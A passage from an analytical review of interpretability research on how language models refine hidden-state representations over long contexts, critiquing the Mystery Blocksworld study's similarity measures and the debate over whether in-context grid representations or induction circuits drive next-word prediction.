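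More likely, the researchers processed the vectors for this figure differently. For example, they may have subtracted a mean over actions and predicates together, which would keep whatever the four actions have in common, or they may not have centred the vectors at all. Either would raise both the matched and mismatched curves, so the height of the matched curve isn't reliable evidence on its own. The gap between the curves is more reliable, because what all the actions share can't by itself make matching actions more similar than mismatched ones.

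### Comparing a vector with an average that contains it

The comparison with the cross-naming representations has a different flaw. Those representations are averages over 14 namings, including the one being compared, so the researchers partly compared each naming's vectors with themselves.

If the 14 vectors for picking up a block were unrelated, all at right angles to each other and equally long, each would have a similarity of $1/\sqrt{14} \approx 0.27$ to their average. With centring, the mismatched similarity would be about −0.09. Both curves would therefore be on the expected sides of zero even if the namings did not agree.

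More generally, if every pair of namings has a matched similarity of $\rho$, each naming's similarity to the average of all 14 is $\sqrt{(1+13\rho)/14}$. The table compares this with each naming's similarity to the average of the other 13.

| Similarity between two namings | To the average of all 14 | To the average of the other 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
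| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

The inflation goes from serious to minor as agreement gets stronger. The table also shows that moderate agreement between pairs looks much stronger when measured against an average, even a fair one, because averaging removes noise.

Taking the reference from 7,000 tokens adds to the problem. Early in a trace, a naming's vectors differ from its own vectors at 7,000 tokens, so their overlap with themselves is small. It grows to its full size as the trace approaches 7,000 tokens. Even if no two namings ever came to agree, the curve would climb toward 0.27 and reach it exactly where the reported curve levels off. The comparison with the original naming is evidence that this is not the whole explanation, because it excluded that naming from the other side and still levelled off at around the same point with references from 4,000 and 10,000 tokens.

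Neuroscientists usually deal with this by leaving one member out of the average. *Sequence learning recodes cortical representations instead of strengthening initial ones* compared each person's brain data with the group average and treated the result as a slight overestimate, or upper bound. It then calculated a lower bound by removing that person from the average. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* recommends using both bounds.

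A stricter test would check whether a rule learned on some namings works on another. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports a test of this kind on recordings from neurons. The researchers trained a classifier to tell apart two contexts signalled by one pair of colours, then tested it on a different pair. By the end of the animals' learning, the classifier worked on the new pair. Single neurons' preferences for one context over the other were uncorrelated across the two colour pairs at first, and correlated at 0.37 after learning.

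Researchers could train a classifier to recognize the four roles from QwQ-32B's hidden states in 13 namings, then test it on the fourteenth. Repeating this at each stage of the trace would show how accuracy changes relative to the 25% expected from guessing. Kharlapenko and colleagues don't describe a test that leaves one naming out.

### The match with ordinary Blocksworld

They ran one comparison that comes close. They extracted vectors for the four actions from traces on ordinary Blocksworld and compared them with the cross-naming representations from the Mystery traces at 7,000 tokens. They skipped the predicates because their plain names are hard to locate in ordinary text. The cross-naming average covers 14 namings but not the plain one, so the plain vectors have no built-in overlap with it, and unrelated vectors would score about zero.

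The similarity started near zero and rose substantially between about 1,000 and 3,500 tokens, the plotted part of the plain traces. This is the study's best evidence that the representations become more abstract, and none of the objections about self-comparison apply to it. The prompts differ in format as well as vocabulary.

This, together with the gap between matched and mismatched actions across the Mystery namings, is fairly strong evidence that by the middle of a trace, the vectors for an action contain a part that depends on which action it is and not on its name, and that this part is larger than it was at the start. Its exact size is less certain. The square of a cosine similarity gives the share of a vector's squared length that lies along the reference direction, so even with a similarity of 0.7, about half of the centred vector's squared length would come from other things, including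 the particular word. Kharlapenko and colleagues write in their conclusion that the encodings become "less dependent on surface-level semantics", which fits the evidence better than the stronger claim in their introduction that the encodings converge "regardless of initial action names".

The starting point near zero is strange, though. QwQ-32B solves 96% of the plain puzzles and presumably represents the meaning of "pick up" well from the first line. If the cross-naming representation encoded that meaning, "pick up" should have matched it from the start, but the plain vectors also had to move toward it.

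Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that refinement is a general part of reasoning and does more than make up for obscure words. They may be right. Even if the model already knows the phrase "pick up", it might need to build a representation of what picking up does in this particular puzzle. But then the change in the Mystery traces is not specifically the discovery of what "attack" means, because the plain traces change in a similar way even though the model already knows their words. Both kinds of trace also shift from discussing the puzzle to writing out moves.

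A smaller complication is that the later points may come disproportionately from puzzles that took the model longer. The plain traces averaged 3,633 tokens, so some had probably ended before the right-hand edge of the plot.

### Same role, or same place in a sentence?

An abstract encoding depends on an item's role in the problem. In Blocksworld, however, an action's role is correlated with where its name occurs, which makes it hard to tell whether an encoding is abstract.

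Picking up and putting down involve one block, while stacking and unstacking involve two. Because the hand starts empty and can hold only one block, a legal plan alternates between moves that fill the hand (pick up, unstack) and moves that empty it (put down, stack). The solved example in the Mystery prompt shows both patterns: feast C from A, succumb C, attack A, overcome A from C. A reader who ignored the rules could identify all four actions by counting the blocks after each name and checking whether the action falls on an odd or even step.

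The cross-naming vectors in the worked example encode only these two facts. The first entry is positive for one-block moves and negative for two-block moves. The second is positive for moves that fill the hand and negative for moves that empty it. These two numbers are enough to produce four separate groups, which are the same in every naming and in ordinary Blocksworld. They would also make stack and unstack more similar to each other than to the one-block moves, as Kharlapenko and colleagues found in QwQ-32B.

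The number of blocks and the alternation both follow from the rules, so they are part of an action's role, and it would be premature to call such a vector superficial. But the vector would not encode that a block must be clear and on the table to be picked up, and a planner needs this information.

The worry is reasonable. Adler and colleagues found that they could predict how a token's average vector changes from layer to layer, in models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B, using only the starting vectors, the model's fixed weights and the average attention from each kind of token to every other kind. This suggests that a token's average vector largely reflects the tokens that appear around it. Late in a trace, "attack" and "illuminate" appear around much the same tokens, namely block letters, step numbers and words such as "then" and "from". Centring removes only the effect of context that all four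 actions share.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) reports that question format affects function vectors, which researchers had often treated as encodings of a concept. Researchers build these vectors from the outputs of a few attention components that drive a model's performance on a task with worked examples, such as giving the opposite of a word. For the same concept, function vectors from open-ended questions were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had an average similarity of 0.90. The outputs of some other components did group by concept across formats, though even these kept some trace of the format. All 14 Mystery namings use one prompt template, so agreement among them can't show that a representation would survive a change of format. The plain prompt does change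 the format, but the model's own sentences may still be alike in the plain and Mystery traces.

To separate a word's role from the sentence around it, researchers need examples in which only one of them changes. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, built such examples from 94 simple sentences. "The lawyer saved the author" describes the same event as "The author was saved by the lawyer" with different grammar, while "The author saved the lawyer" keeps the grammar and reverses the event. In four language models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, the overall similarity of the hidden states followed the grammar and not who saved whom. Some attention components did track the roles, but this information had little influence on the overall vectors. These were small models without training for reasoning, so the result may not carry over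 to QwQ-32B, but the design would. Researchers could compare "attack" in a plan with "illuminate" in a discussion of the rules (same role, different kind of sentence) and with "silence" in a plan (different role, same kind of sentence). If the vectors mainly encode role, "attack" should be more similar to "illuminate" than to "silence".

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used an even tighter comparison, in which the word and its position stay the same and only its role changes. They gave Llama3-70B short sequences in one of two patterns. Both "cat dog cat" and "dog cat cat" end in "cat", but its role differs because it repeats the first word in one and the second word in the other. The outputs of certain attention components in early layers grouped by role rather than by word. So a language model can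 encode a role separately from both word and position, at least in a very simple task.

A similar test for the puzzle would use two prompts that are identical except that "attack" and "succumb" trade rules. Both are one-block moves, so the sentences could stay the same. After the model reasoned about each version, the researchers would add the same sentence to both traces, such as "Consider the action attack", and compare the hidden states at "attack". Since the word and its sentence would be identical, the vector should match the average for picking up in one version and for putting down in the other. Adding the sentence at 1,000, 4,000 and 7,000 tokens would also show whether the vectors change over the trace even when the surrounding sentence stays the same.

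Even then, attention could bring in information from earlier steps of a plan, where "attack" followed an even step in one version and an odd step in the other. Ruling that out requires a different puzzle, with two moves that involve the same number of blocks and come at the same points in a plan but have different preconditions, such as picking up a block from the table and picking one up from a shelf. If the vectors for these moves separated in the same way across namings, differences in block count or step position could not explain it.

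## Do other models and tasks show the same change?

If QwQ-32B refines its representations because of its training for long reasoning, its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, should refine them less. To test this, Kharlapenko and colleagues took traces that QwQ had written, ran them through both models, and recorded the hidden states that each model computed for the action words.

The two models behaved almost alike. The researchers used the original Mystery naming's action vectors at 7,000 tokens as a reference. The other namings' vectors moved toward it in both models, slightly more slowly in the base model. The researchers think the base model lagged because it didn't write the traces, so they are unnatural text for it. In both models, the action vectors from ordinary Blocksworld traces also moved toward the Mystery ones, by comparable amounts.

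The base model solved none of the Mystery puzzles. Its own traces averaged only 1,390 tokens, so they typically ended long before 7,000.

The two models could still arrive at different encodings despite their similar curves. Each curve appears to compare a model only with itself, and shows that its vectors for different namings become more alike. Comparing the base model's vector for "attack" directly with QwQ's at the same point in the same trace would show whether the encodings match, but Kharlapenko and colleagues don't report this comparison.

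### Four more models

They also repeated the comparison with the cross-naming representations in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, Llama Nemotron 49B, and the instruct and base versions of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. In all four, the similarity between matching actions rose substantially and levelled off at around 7,000 tokens. The rise was slightly slower in the Seed base model than in the instruct model. In plots, the action vectors of R1-Distill, Nemotron and the Seed instruct model also grouped by role in the deeper layers, as in QwQ.

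The shared levelling-off point is weaker evidence than it looks because, as with QwQ, each naming is compared with an average that includes it, which pulls every model's curve toward a peak at 7,000 tokens. The rise itself is stronger evidence, since it appeared in models from several developers.

On the original Mystery naming, R1-Distill solved 8% of the puzzles, Nemotron 19%, and QwQ 35%. A model can evidently refine its representations and still fail at most puzzles. Models that refine them more might solve more puzzles, but four or five models that also differ in size and training are too few to tell.

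### Can refinement explain the advantage of reasoning models?

Since the base model's vectors change in nearly the same way, refinement alone cannot explain the reasoning model's advantage. Kharlapenko and colleagues accept this and conclude that refinement is a general property of large language models, and that reasoning models differ because they "naturally produce the extended context needed to use these adaptations". On this view, training leads the model to write long traces, which refine its representations and so lead to correct plans. Refinement would then be a necessary step that the base model never reaches without help.

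This reply is reasonable, but it attributes most of the explanation to the writing rather than the representations. It also implies that a base model given the first 7,000 tokens of a good QwQ trace should be able to finish the puzzle almost as well as QwQ. In the closest thing to a test of this, the researchers tried to steer the base model on QwQ's traces and saw no noticeable improvement, because the base model broke down over such long contexts. So the base model can refine its vectors while reading a trace that it can't competently continue. Reasoning training probably adds the ability to keep working over a long text as well as the habit of writing one.

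Models with longer traces aren't always more accurate either. GPT-4.1 scored higher than R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on the Mystery puzzles, though its traces were less than half as long.

### What does reasoning training change inside a model?

A base model may have the same representations as the reasoning model trained from it but use them differently. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a case of this in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. The paper studies backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another.

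Like Kharlapenko and colleagues, they ran both models over the reasoning model's traces. For each model, they averaged the layer-10 hidden states from 8 to 13 tokens before the points where the reasoning model backtracked, then subtracted the overall average across the traces. The resulting steering vectors, one per model, had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. The Blocksworld study lacks this kind of direct comparison between models.

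They then added each vector to each model's hidden states during generation and counted how often the model wrote "wait" or "hmm". Both vectors made the reasoning model backtrack, and the base model's vector worked about as well as the reasoning model's own. The base model therefore already computes something that the reasoning model uses as a cue to backtrack. Neither vector made the base model backtrack, so it doesn't use the cue that way itself.

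The vector does more than raise the probability of the word "wait", and it increased backtracking much more than vectors for other kinds of reasoning step did. Random noise also increased backtracking somewhat. But Ward and colleagues found the vector's direction throughout the traces, even where no backtracking followed, so it can be only part of the mechanism. They present the result as an existence proof from one pair of models.

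The same could be true of refined action vectors. The matching curves don't rule out the possibility that QwQ and its base model encode "attack" almost identically after 7,000 tokens, but only QwQ uses the encoding to choose a legal move.

Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, also found that much of the structure predates reasoning training. They had three versions of Llama 3.1 8B (base, instruction-tuned and R1-distilled) solve mathematics problems in numbered steps, and trained simple classifiers to identify each step from the hidden state just before it began. For nearly every pair of versions, classifiers trained on one were over 90% accurate on the other. The clearest difference was in the hidden state just before the final answer. A classifier could identify it at the lowest layer with over 99% accuracy in the distilled model, compared with 93% in the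 base model and 80% in the instruction-tuned one. Steps 3 to 5 were slightly harder to tell apart in the distilled model. Each version wrote its own solutions, so some of these differences may come from the text.

Harrasse and colleagues argue for a larger change. Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, took the hidden state at the end of each sentence in a trace and compressed it to a short vector $z_t$. They then modelled the trace as a system that switches between a few regimes, each with its own rule for how one sentence's vector leads to the next:

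$$z_{t+1} = A_{s_t} z_t + b_{s_t} + \varepsilon_t.$$

Here $s_t$ is the regime at sentence $t$, the matrix $A$ and vector $b$ define that regime's rule, and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. Persistence is the share of sentences after which the regime stays the same. Transition structure measures how far the switching departs from uniform, where every regime is equally likely to come next.

| Base model and reasoning model | Persistence, base | Persistence, reasoning | Transition structure, base | Transition structure, reasoning |
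|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B and R1 distillation | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and R1 distillation | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-14B and R1 distillation | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Persistence rose clearly in only one pair, despite the paper's title. For QwQ, it rose from 0.74 to 0.79, so a regime lasts about 4.8 sentences on average instead of 3.8. The standard deviations across datasets and runs were 0.08 and 0.04. Transition structure rose in every pair, but least for QwQ.

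Harrasse and colleagues found that the differences remained on problems both models solved. Shuffling the sentences sharply reduced persistence, so the regimes depend on the order of the text. But each model wrote its own traces here too, and a model that spends ten sentences in a row checking its work will produce longer runs of similar hidden states than one that writes a short solution. Running the base model over the reasoning model's traces would show how much of the difference remains when the text is the same.

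The researchers also shifted a base model's hidden states toward the reasoning model's transitions while the base model generated text, and its performance improved on hard problems that it had consistently failed. Because the problems were chosen for those failures, its score could only stay the same or rise, so the improvement needs to be compared with the effect of other shifts of the same size.

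### Changes that build up

Other studies have found that hidden states can improve gradually as the context grows, even in models without reasoning training. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, gave the base version of Gemma-2-27B sequences of words generated by random walks on a grid that the model wasn't shown. They measured the angle between successive steps from one token's hidden state to the next, where smaller angles mean a straighter path. As the context grew from 64 to 1,024 tokens, the paths straightened in the middle layers and the model got better at predicting which words could come next.

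The pattern did not hold for every task. When the model saw eight question-and-answer examples of a task, such as matching countries to capitals, the paths straightened only in some parts of the prompt, and the straightening was unrelated to whether the model answered correctly. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that models adapt to different kinds of context in different ways.

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied prompts made of examples. They copied the hidden state at the colon after the last "A" into a prompt with no examples and checked whether the model could then do the task. For 12 of 14 simple tasks, this worked better the more examples the original prompt contained. In the Gemma 3 models they tested, the copied vectors also varied less as the number of examples grew, as though the encoding were becoming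 stable.

This is close to refinement, since the same symbol recurs and its hidden state gets more useful each time. But hidden states from most other tokens in the prompt, such as the "Q" or the colon after it, did not reliably transfer the task, even though a classifier could still identify the task from them. The information became usable just where the model was about to answer, and became less usable between those points.

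### Changes that come and go

*Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) reports an even clearer on-and-off pattern during reasoning. Ministral 3 8B Reasoning evaluated nested true-or-false expressions with up to 31 operations, working through them in a fixed order and writing down each result. It got the final answer right on 254 of 256 expressions, but on only 59% when it had to answer immediately.

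At each point in the text, the researchers asked how easily a flat boundary could separate the traces in which a given operation came out true from those in which it came out false. Their measure, manifold capacity, is

$$\alpha = \frac{2}{N^*},$$

where $N^*$ is roughly the number of random dimensions in which the two groups are still separable. If the groups can be separated in 4 random dimensions, the capacity is 0.5, and if they need 20, it is 0.1. High capacity means that the distinction is prominent in the hidden states, so a later layer could pick it up easily.

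The capacity for each operation peaked just before the model wrote the result, then fell almost to the level expected by chance. A trained classifier could still read the result with over 90% accuracy while the model worked on the next two operations, so the information was still there, though no longer prominent. Capacity rose again, less sharply, when the model needed the result for a larger operation. This second rise also occurred when the researchers stopped the model from writing out the earlier results at that point, so it was not just preparation for writing them.

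Chun and colleagues found the same pulses when the model had to decide whether applicants described in prose met a set of criteria. The pulses also appeared in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, so this pattern isn't unique to reasoning models either.

These pulses are compatible with the smooth curves from Blocksworld because the two studies track different things. Chun and colleagues tracked a value, such as whether operation 11 came out true. The nearest equivalent in the puzzle is whether block A is "province" (clear) at a particular moment, which changes from move to move. Kharlapenko and colleagues tracked the role of a word, and the role of "attack" stays the same throughout the puzzle. A model could keep its representation of each role stable while representing each value only when needed.

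A conversation can also reverse how a model represents true and false answers. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to find a direction in Gemma 3 27B's representations that separates true answers to yes-or-no questions from false ones. They then inserted conversations before the questions and measured the answers along the same direction. After a conversation in which the model appeared to claim consciousness, answers labelled false scored as truer than those labelled true on questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences. The conversation had little effect on the scores for basic science questions.

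The researchers mostly had Gemma read scripts it hadn't written, and the effect was similar when Gemma took part in the conversation itself. In the Blocksworld experiment, too, reading a trace was enough to change the base model's representations. When the script had two models argue about whether they were conscious, the direction flipped back and forth as the speaker changed. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations follow the model's current role rather than reflect a lasting change of belief.

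Nobody has tested whether refinement reverses when the rules change, because the rules in Mystery Blocksworld stay fixed. Researchers could test this by telling the model, after 7,000 tokens, that "attack" and "succumb" have swapped rules, and then tracking the two words' vectors. If the vectors swapped within a few mentions of the words, the encodings would depend on the current rules and not on a slow accumulation of text. If the swap took thousands of tokens or never happened, the earlier text would have a lasting influence on the encodings.

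### Measures that follow something else

Some studies of hidden states in reasoning models use similar terms but don't track the same word through the chain of thought. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (Furuya and Tanimura, 2026) measured how far the hidden state moves from each token to the next, giving more weight to the layers that change it most. For Qwen3-4B, the average movement was smallest in the base model, larger in the reasoning model with thinking mode off, and largest with thinking mode on.

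Such movement is large when neighbouring tokens have very different vectors. It could be large in a trace where "attack" always has the same vector, and small in one where that vector drifts steadily over thousands of tokens. Movement also isn't a dependable sign of better reasoning. When Furuya and Tanimura fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on worked solutions, accuracy on those problems rose slightly while movement fell. Movement also predicted which answers to a set of mathematics problems were correct only about as well as the number of tokens did. The table gives the chance that each measure ranks a random correct trace above a random incorrect one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the token count ranks shorter traces higher.

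| Model | Hidden-state movement | Token count |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (reasoning) | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (non-reasoning) | 0.56 | 0.79 |

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, used GPT-5 to label passages by which of eight operations the model was performing, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic. They then trained classifiers to recognize the operation from the hidden states. For Qwen3-8B, the average score on the same 0.5-to-1 scale was 0.94, compared with 0.85 for a classifier given only the words and 0.72 for one given only the position in the trace. The labels are imperfect, since they matched the majority of human annotators on 76% of a small sample.

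Jeong and colleagues also found that identical tokens had different hidden states in the middle layers depending on the operation around them. This makes it more plausible that some of the change in the representation of "attack" comes from the model's switch to writing plans. That part of the change would disappear if the model went back to discussing the rules, so the finding matters for how to interpret refinement, though it isn't evidence of it.

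### How lasting is the change?

The best evidence for lasting change comes from the Blocksworld study, in QwQ and the five other models, at least up to the point where the plots end. Hosseini and colleagues add support over much shorter contexts, and Li and colleagues add support for one recurring symbol. The results on true-or-false expressions show brief changes, and those on conversations show reversible ones. The findings on regimes, step numbers, operations and token-to-token movements aren't evidence for or against lasting refinement, because none of them tracks the same word through a trace.

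Even in Blocksworld, the change may not last between mentions of an action. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured hidden states only at each mention and the token just before it. If the information about what "attack" does faded after every mention and returned at the next one, their curves would look the same. The curves show that the model computes a more role-like vector each time the word comes up, which is all that refinement requires, but they leave open what happens in between. Measuring manifold capacity for the four roles at every token, including the hundreds with no action word nearby, would show whether the information stays prominent between mentions.

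## Does a model use the new meanings it represents?

A word's hidden states can take on a new meaning that the model never uses. Researchers have studied this most closely in a task much simpler than Blocksworld. In the simpler task, a model reads a long list of everyday words and predicts the next one. Kharlapenko and colleagues adapted their method of averaging hidden states from this work, so the dispute over what the work shows matters for their results too.

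### A grid of words

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They started at one word and repeatedly moved to a random neighbour (above, below, left or right), listing each word along the way. They gave the list, but not the grid, to Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model. Any neighbour of the current word is a correct next word.

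The researchers averaged each word's hidden states over its occurrences in the last 50 tokens, then plotted the 16 averages along their two main directions of variation. With enough context, the plot for layer 26 (of 32) showed a slightly uneven 4-by-4 grid, with each word next to its neighbours. The same happened with words arranged in a ring or a honeycomb. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, presumably because both are fruit, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their positions in the ring.

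The old meanings remained when the researchers arranged the days of the week in a shuffled ring. The two main directions in the hidden states still showed the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared only in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions followed the new ring anyway, so a structure can match what the model does without dominating the hidden states. "Attack" might similarly keep its ordinary meaning in QwQ-32B's most prominent directions and have its puzzle role in others.

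### Dirichlet energy

To measure how well the vectors match a graph, Park and colleagues used Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between neighbours:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\|h_i - h_j\|^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average hidden state of word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Low energy means that neighbours have similar vectors.

Suppose "apple", "bird" and "milk" stand in a row, and each word's vector has only one entry. Early in the list, the entries are 0, 4 and 1. The squared distances between neighbours are 16 and 9, and the formula counts each pair in both directions, so the energy is $2 \times (16 + 9) = 50$. Later, the entries are 0, 2 and 4, and the energy is $2 \times (4 + 4) = 16$.

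The energy would also fall if all the vectors shrank, and it would be zero if they were identical. To guard against this, Lepori and colleagues divide the energy by the same sum over all pairs of words. In the example, the result falls from $50/52 = 0.96$ to $16/48 = 0.33$, because "apple" and "milk" moved apart while the neighbours moved closer together.

### The case that the grid helps

Park and colleagues measured accuracy as the total probability the model gives to valid next words. As the list grew, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They concluded that the reorganization "allows the model to perform well" on the task.

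Timing alone is weak evidence, since a third process could drive both changes. The obvious candidate is that the model copies neighbours it has already seen. To test this, the researchers calculated how a perfect memorizer would do. If each token is a random choice among $n$ words, the probability that a given word has occurred at least once in $l$ tokens is

$$1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^l.$$

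With 25 words, this is already 87% after 50 tokens. Llama instead improved slowly at first and then faster. A version that needed two occurrences of each word didn't fit either. These results rule out perfect copying after one or two occurrences, but not copying that becomes more reliable with each repetition.

Their better evidence is an intervention, which they describe as preliminary. They changed the coordinates of the last word's hidden state along the two main directions to match another word's. If the grid position matters, the model should then predict neighbours of that other word. On the grid, its top prediction was such a neighbour 57% of the time when they changed two coordinates and 68% when they changed three, compared with 17% when they changed nothing and 16% with a random vector. On the ring, the figures were 61% with two coordinates and 77% with three, compared with 20%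 with no change.

The coordinates affect the predictions, but they also help to distinguish the 16 words from one another. Giving "apple" the coordinates of "sand" may lead later layers to treat the current word as "sand" and retrieve what followed "sand" earlier in the list. In that case, the model would be using the coordinates to identify the word, without using the layout of the grid.

### Copying pairs of words

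Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a blog post for the ICLR 2026 conference, that the model solves the task by copying and that the grid is a by-product. The explanation involves attention heads, the attention computations that each layer runs side by side, each with its own weights. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads.

An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. A previous-token head attends to the token just before the current one and copies information about it. When the list contains "apple bird", this head adds to the hidden state at "bird" the information that "apple" came before. When "apple" comes up again, an induction head attends to the earlier position that followed "apple", which holds "bird", and raises the probability of "bird". If "apple house" has also occurred, the induction head splits the probability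 between "bird" and "house".

Consecutive words in the list are always neighbours on the grid, so every word the circuit copies is a valid answer. The model can therefore answer correctly without any information about how the words are arranged.

To find these heads, Arditi gave the model random sequences of 32 tokens, each repeated once, and ranked the heads by how strongly they showed each attention pattern. He then set the output of the top heads to zero during the grid task.

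| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| none | about 0.90 | clear |
| top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 | still there |
| top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 | gone |

Switching off 32 random heads left accuracy at about 0.85. Switching off four induction heads lowered it to 0.60, and switching off two previous-token heads lowered it slightly more.

The most informative result is that switching off induction heads cut accuracy by more than half, even though the hidden states still formed a grid. The grid alone is therefore not enough for the model to do the task. It could still contribute, but switching off previous-token heads can't show whether it does, because that removes both the grid and an essential part of the copying circuit.

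With the top 32 induction heads off, the model still reached 0.40, compared with about 0.19 for guessing, and kept improving as the list grew. The conference abstract of Arditi's post therefore goes too far in stating that induction circuits can "fully" explain performance. Weaker induction heads lower in the ranking could account for the remaining performance, but so could something else.

### How mixing neighbours draws a grid

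If the model only copies pairs, why do its hidden states form a grid? Arditi suggests that previous-token heads cause this too. They add part of the preceding word's vector to the current one, and the preceding word is always a neighbour. Over many occurrences, "apple" follows each of its neighbours about equally often, so its average vector becomes its own vector plus the average of its neighbours' vectors:

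$$\tilde e_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

$N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$.

Four words in a row are enough to show the effect. Assume their starting vectors $a$, $b$, $m$ and $s$ each have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, as random vectors in a high-dimensional space nearly are.

| Word | Before mixing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| apple | $a$ | $a + b$ |
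| bird | $b$ | $b + \tfrac12 a + \tfrac12 m$ |
| milk | $m$ | $m + \tfrac12 b + \tfrac12 s$ |
| sand | $s$ | $s + m$ |

Before mixing, the squared distance between any two words is 2, so the vectors don't reflect the order of the row. After mixing, "apple" and "bird" differ by $\tfrac12 a - \tfrac12 m$, so the squared distance between them is 0.5. It is also 0.5 between "milk" and "sand", and it is 1 between "bird" and "milk". It is 2.5 between words two steps apart and 4 between "apple" and "sand", which are at the two ends. The vectors now reflect the order of the row, and the Dirichlet energy, as a share of the total over all pairs, has dropped from 0.50 to 0.18.

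Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 numbers each, and a single step of mixing produced a clear 4-by-4 grid. Park and colleagues had proved that vectors which minimize the energy without collapsing would show the graph when plotted along their two main directions, and had suggested that the model implicitly searches for low-energy vectors. But mixing lowers the energy without any search, so a falling energy doesn't show that a model has inferred the layout.

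The hidden states of single occurrences also fit the mixing account. The hidden state of "math" tended to lie between the average for "math" and the average for the word before it, whether that was "plane" or "egg".

Arditi lists several limits of this argument. The formula adds an intact copy of the preceding word's vector, but a real head transforms that vector and discards much of it. The formula also has only one step, while the model has many heads and layers. More seriously, previous-token heads are active from the start of the list, but the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. Better averaging doesn't explain the delay, because the researchers average over a window of fixed size. The argument also covers only a task that copying can solve.

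### Is the grid only a by-product?

Two replies to the post argue that the model partly relies on the grid. *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (Ransome, 2026) removed the three directions in Llama's hidden states that held most of the grid. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions left it at 89.7%. Switching off the top 32 "copy heads" (apparently Arditi's previous-token heads) reduced accuracy to 28%. Switching off these heads and removing the grid directions reduced it to 20%, barely above guessing. Ransome concludes that the grid is a significant part of how these heads help.

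Removing random directions is too weak a control. Three random directions out of 4,096 contain, on average, less than a thousandth of the variation in the vectors, while the three that Ransome removed are among those along which the words differ most. Removing those three may make it harder for the model to tell the words apart, whatever their layout. The further drop from 28% to 20% also suggests this, because Arditi found that switching off the previous-token heads had already destroyed the grid. A fairer comparison would remove directions along which the words differ just as much but don't form a grid.

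Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, gave Llama lists that alternated between walks on a grid and walks on a ring, using the same 16 words for both. They found both shapes in the hidden states at once, in directions at right angles to each other, and argue that mere copying would have blended them. This may be right, but they did not test whether the mixing formula produces a blend when applied to two graphs at once. In their own measurements, the normalized energy also rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as a ring walk grew longer, though a closer match to the ring should have lowered it.

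They also copied the last word's hidden state from a grid list into a ring list that ended in the same word. The effect was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30, on a scale where 1 means that the model's preference for grid neighbours is fully restored. The layer 30 result is little surprise, since the model computes its prediction from the final position's hidden state and has only one layer left to change it.

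The copied state also raised the scores of grid neighbours that had never appeared beside the current word in the ring list. Kowalyshyn and colleagues treat this as evidence that the model was not copying earlier word pairs. However, the state came from a 1,400-token grid list, which would have contained each pair of neighbours about 58 times on average. Induction heads could have predicted the neighbours from those repeated pairs, and the patch would then have carried the prediction over to the ring list.

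Kowalyshyn and colleagues also ran a steering experiment, which is harder to explain by copying alone. They took the average difference between hidden states in grid lists and ring lists, and added this vector to the last position in new ring lists. This moved the model's preference 45% of the way toward the grid, compared with 2% for a random vector of the same length. The hidden states therefore contain some general signal about which graph the list comes from, and later layers respond to it. But the vector had much less effect on neighbours that the ring list had not shown. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and a representation of the graph work together. The head experiments suggest that copying accounts for most of the model's performance on this task, and it is unsettled how much the representation adds.

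### Using the grid later, or for something else

A model that has learned the layout should be able to use it in other ways. Lepori and colleagues tested this on grids and on lines of words, using four open-weight models (three sizes of Gemma 3, and OLMo-2-13B).

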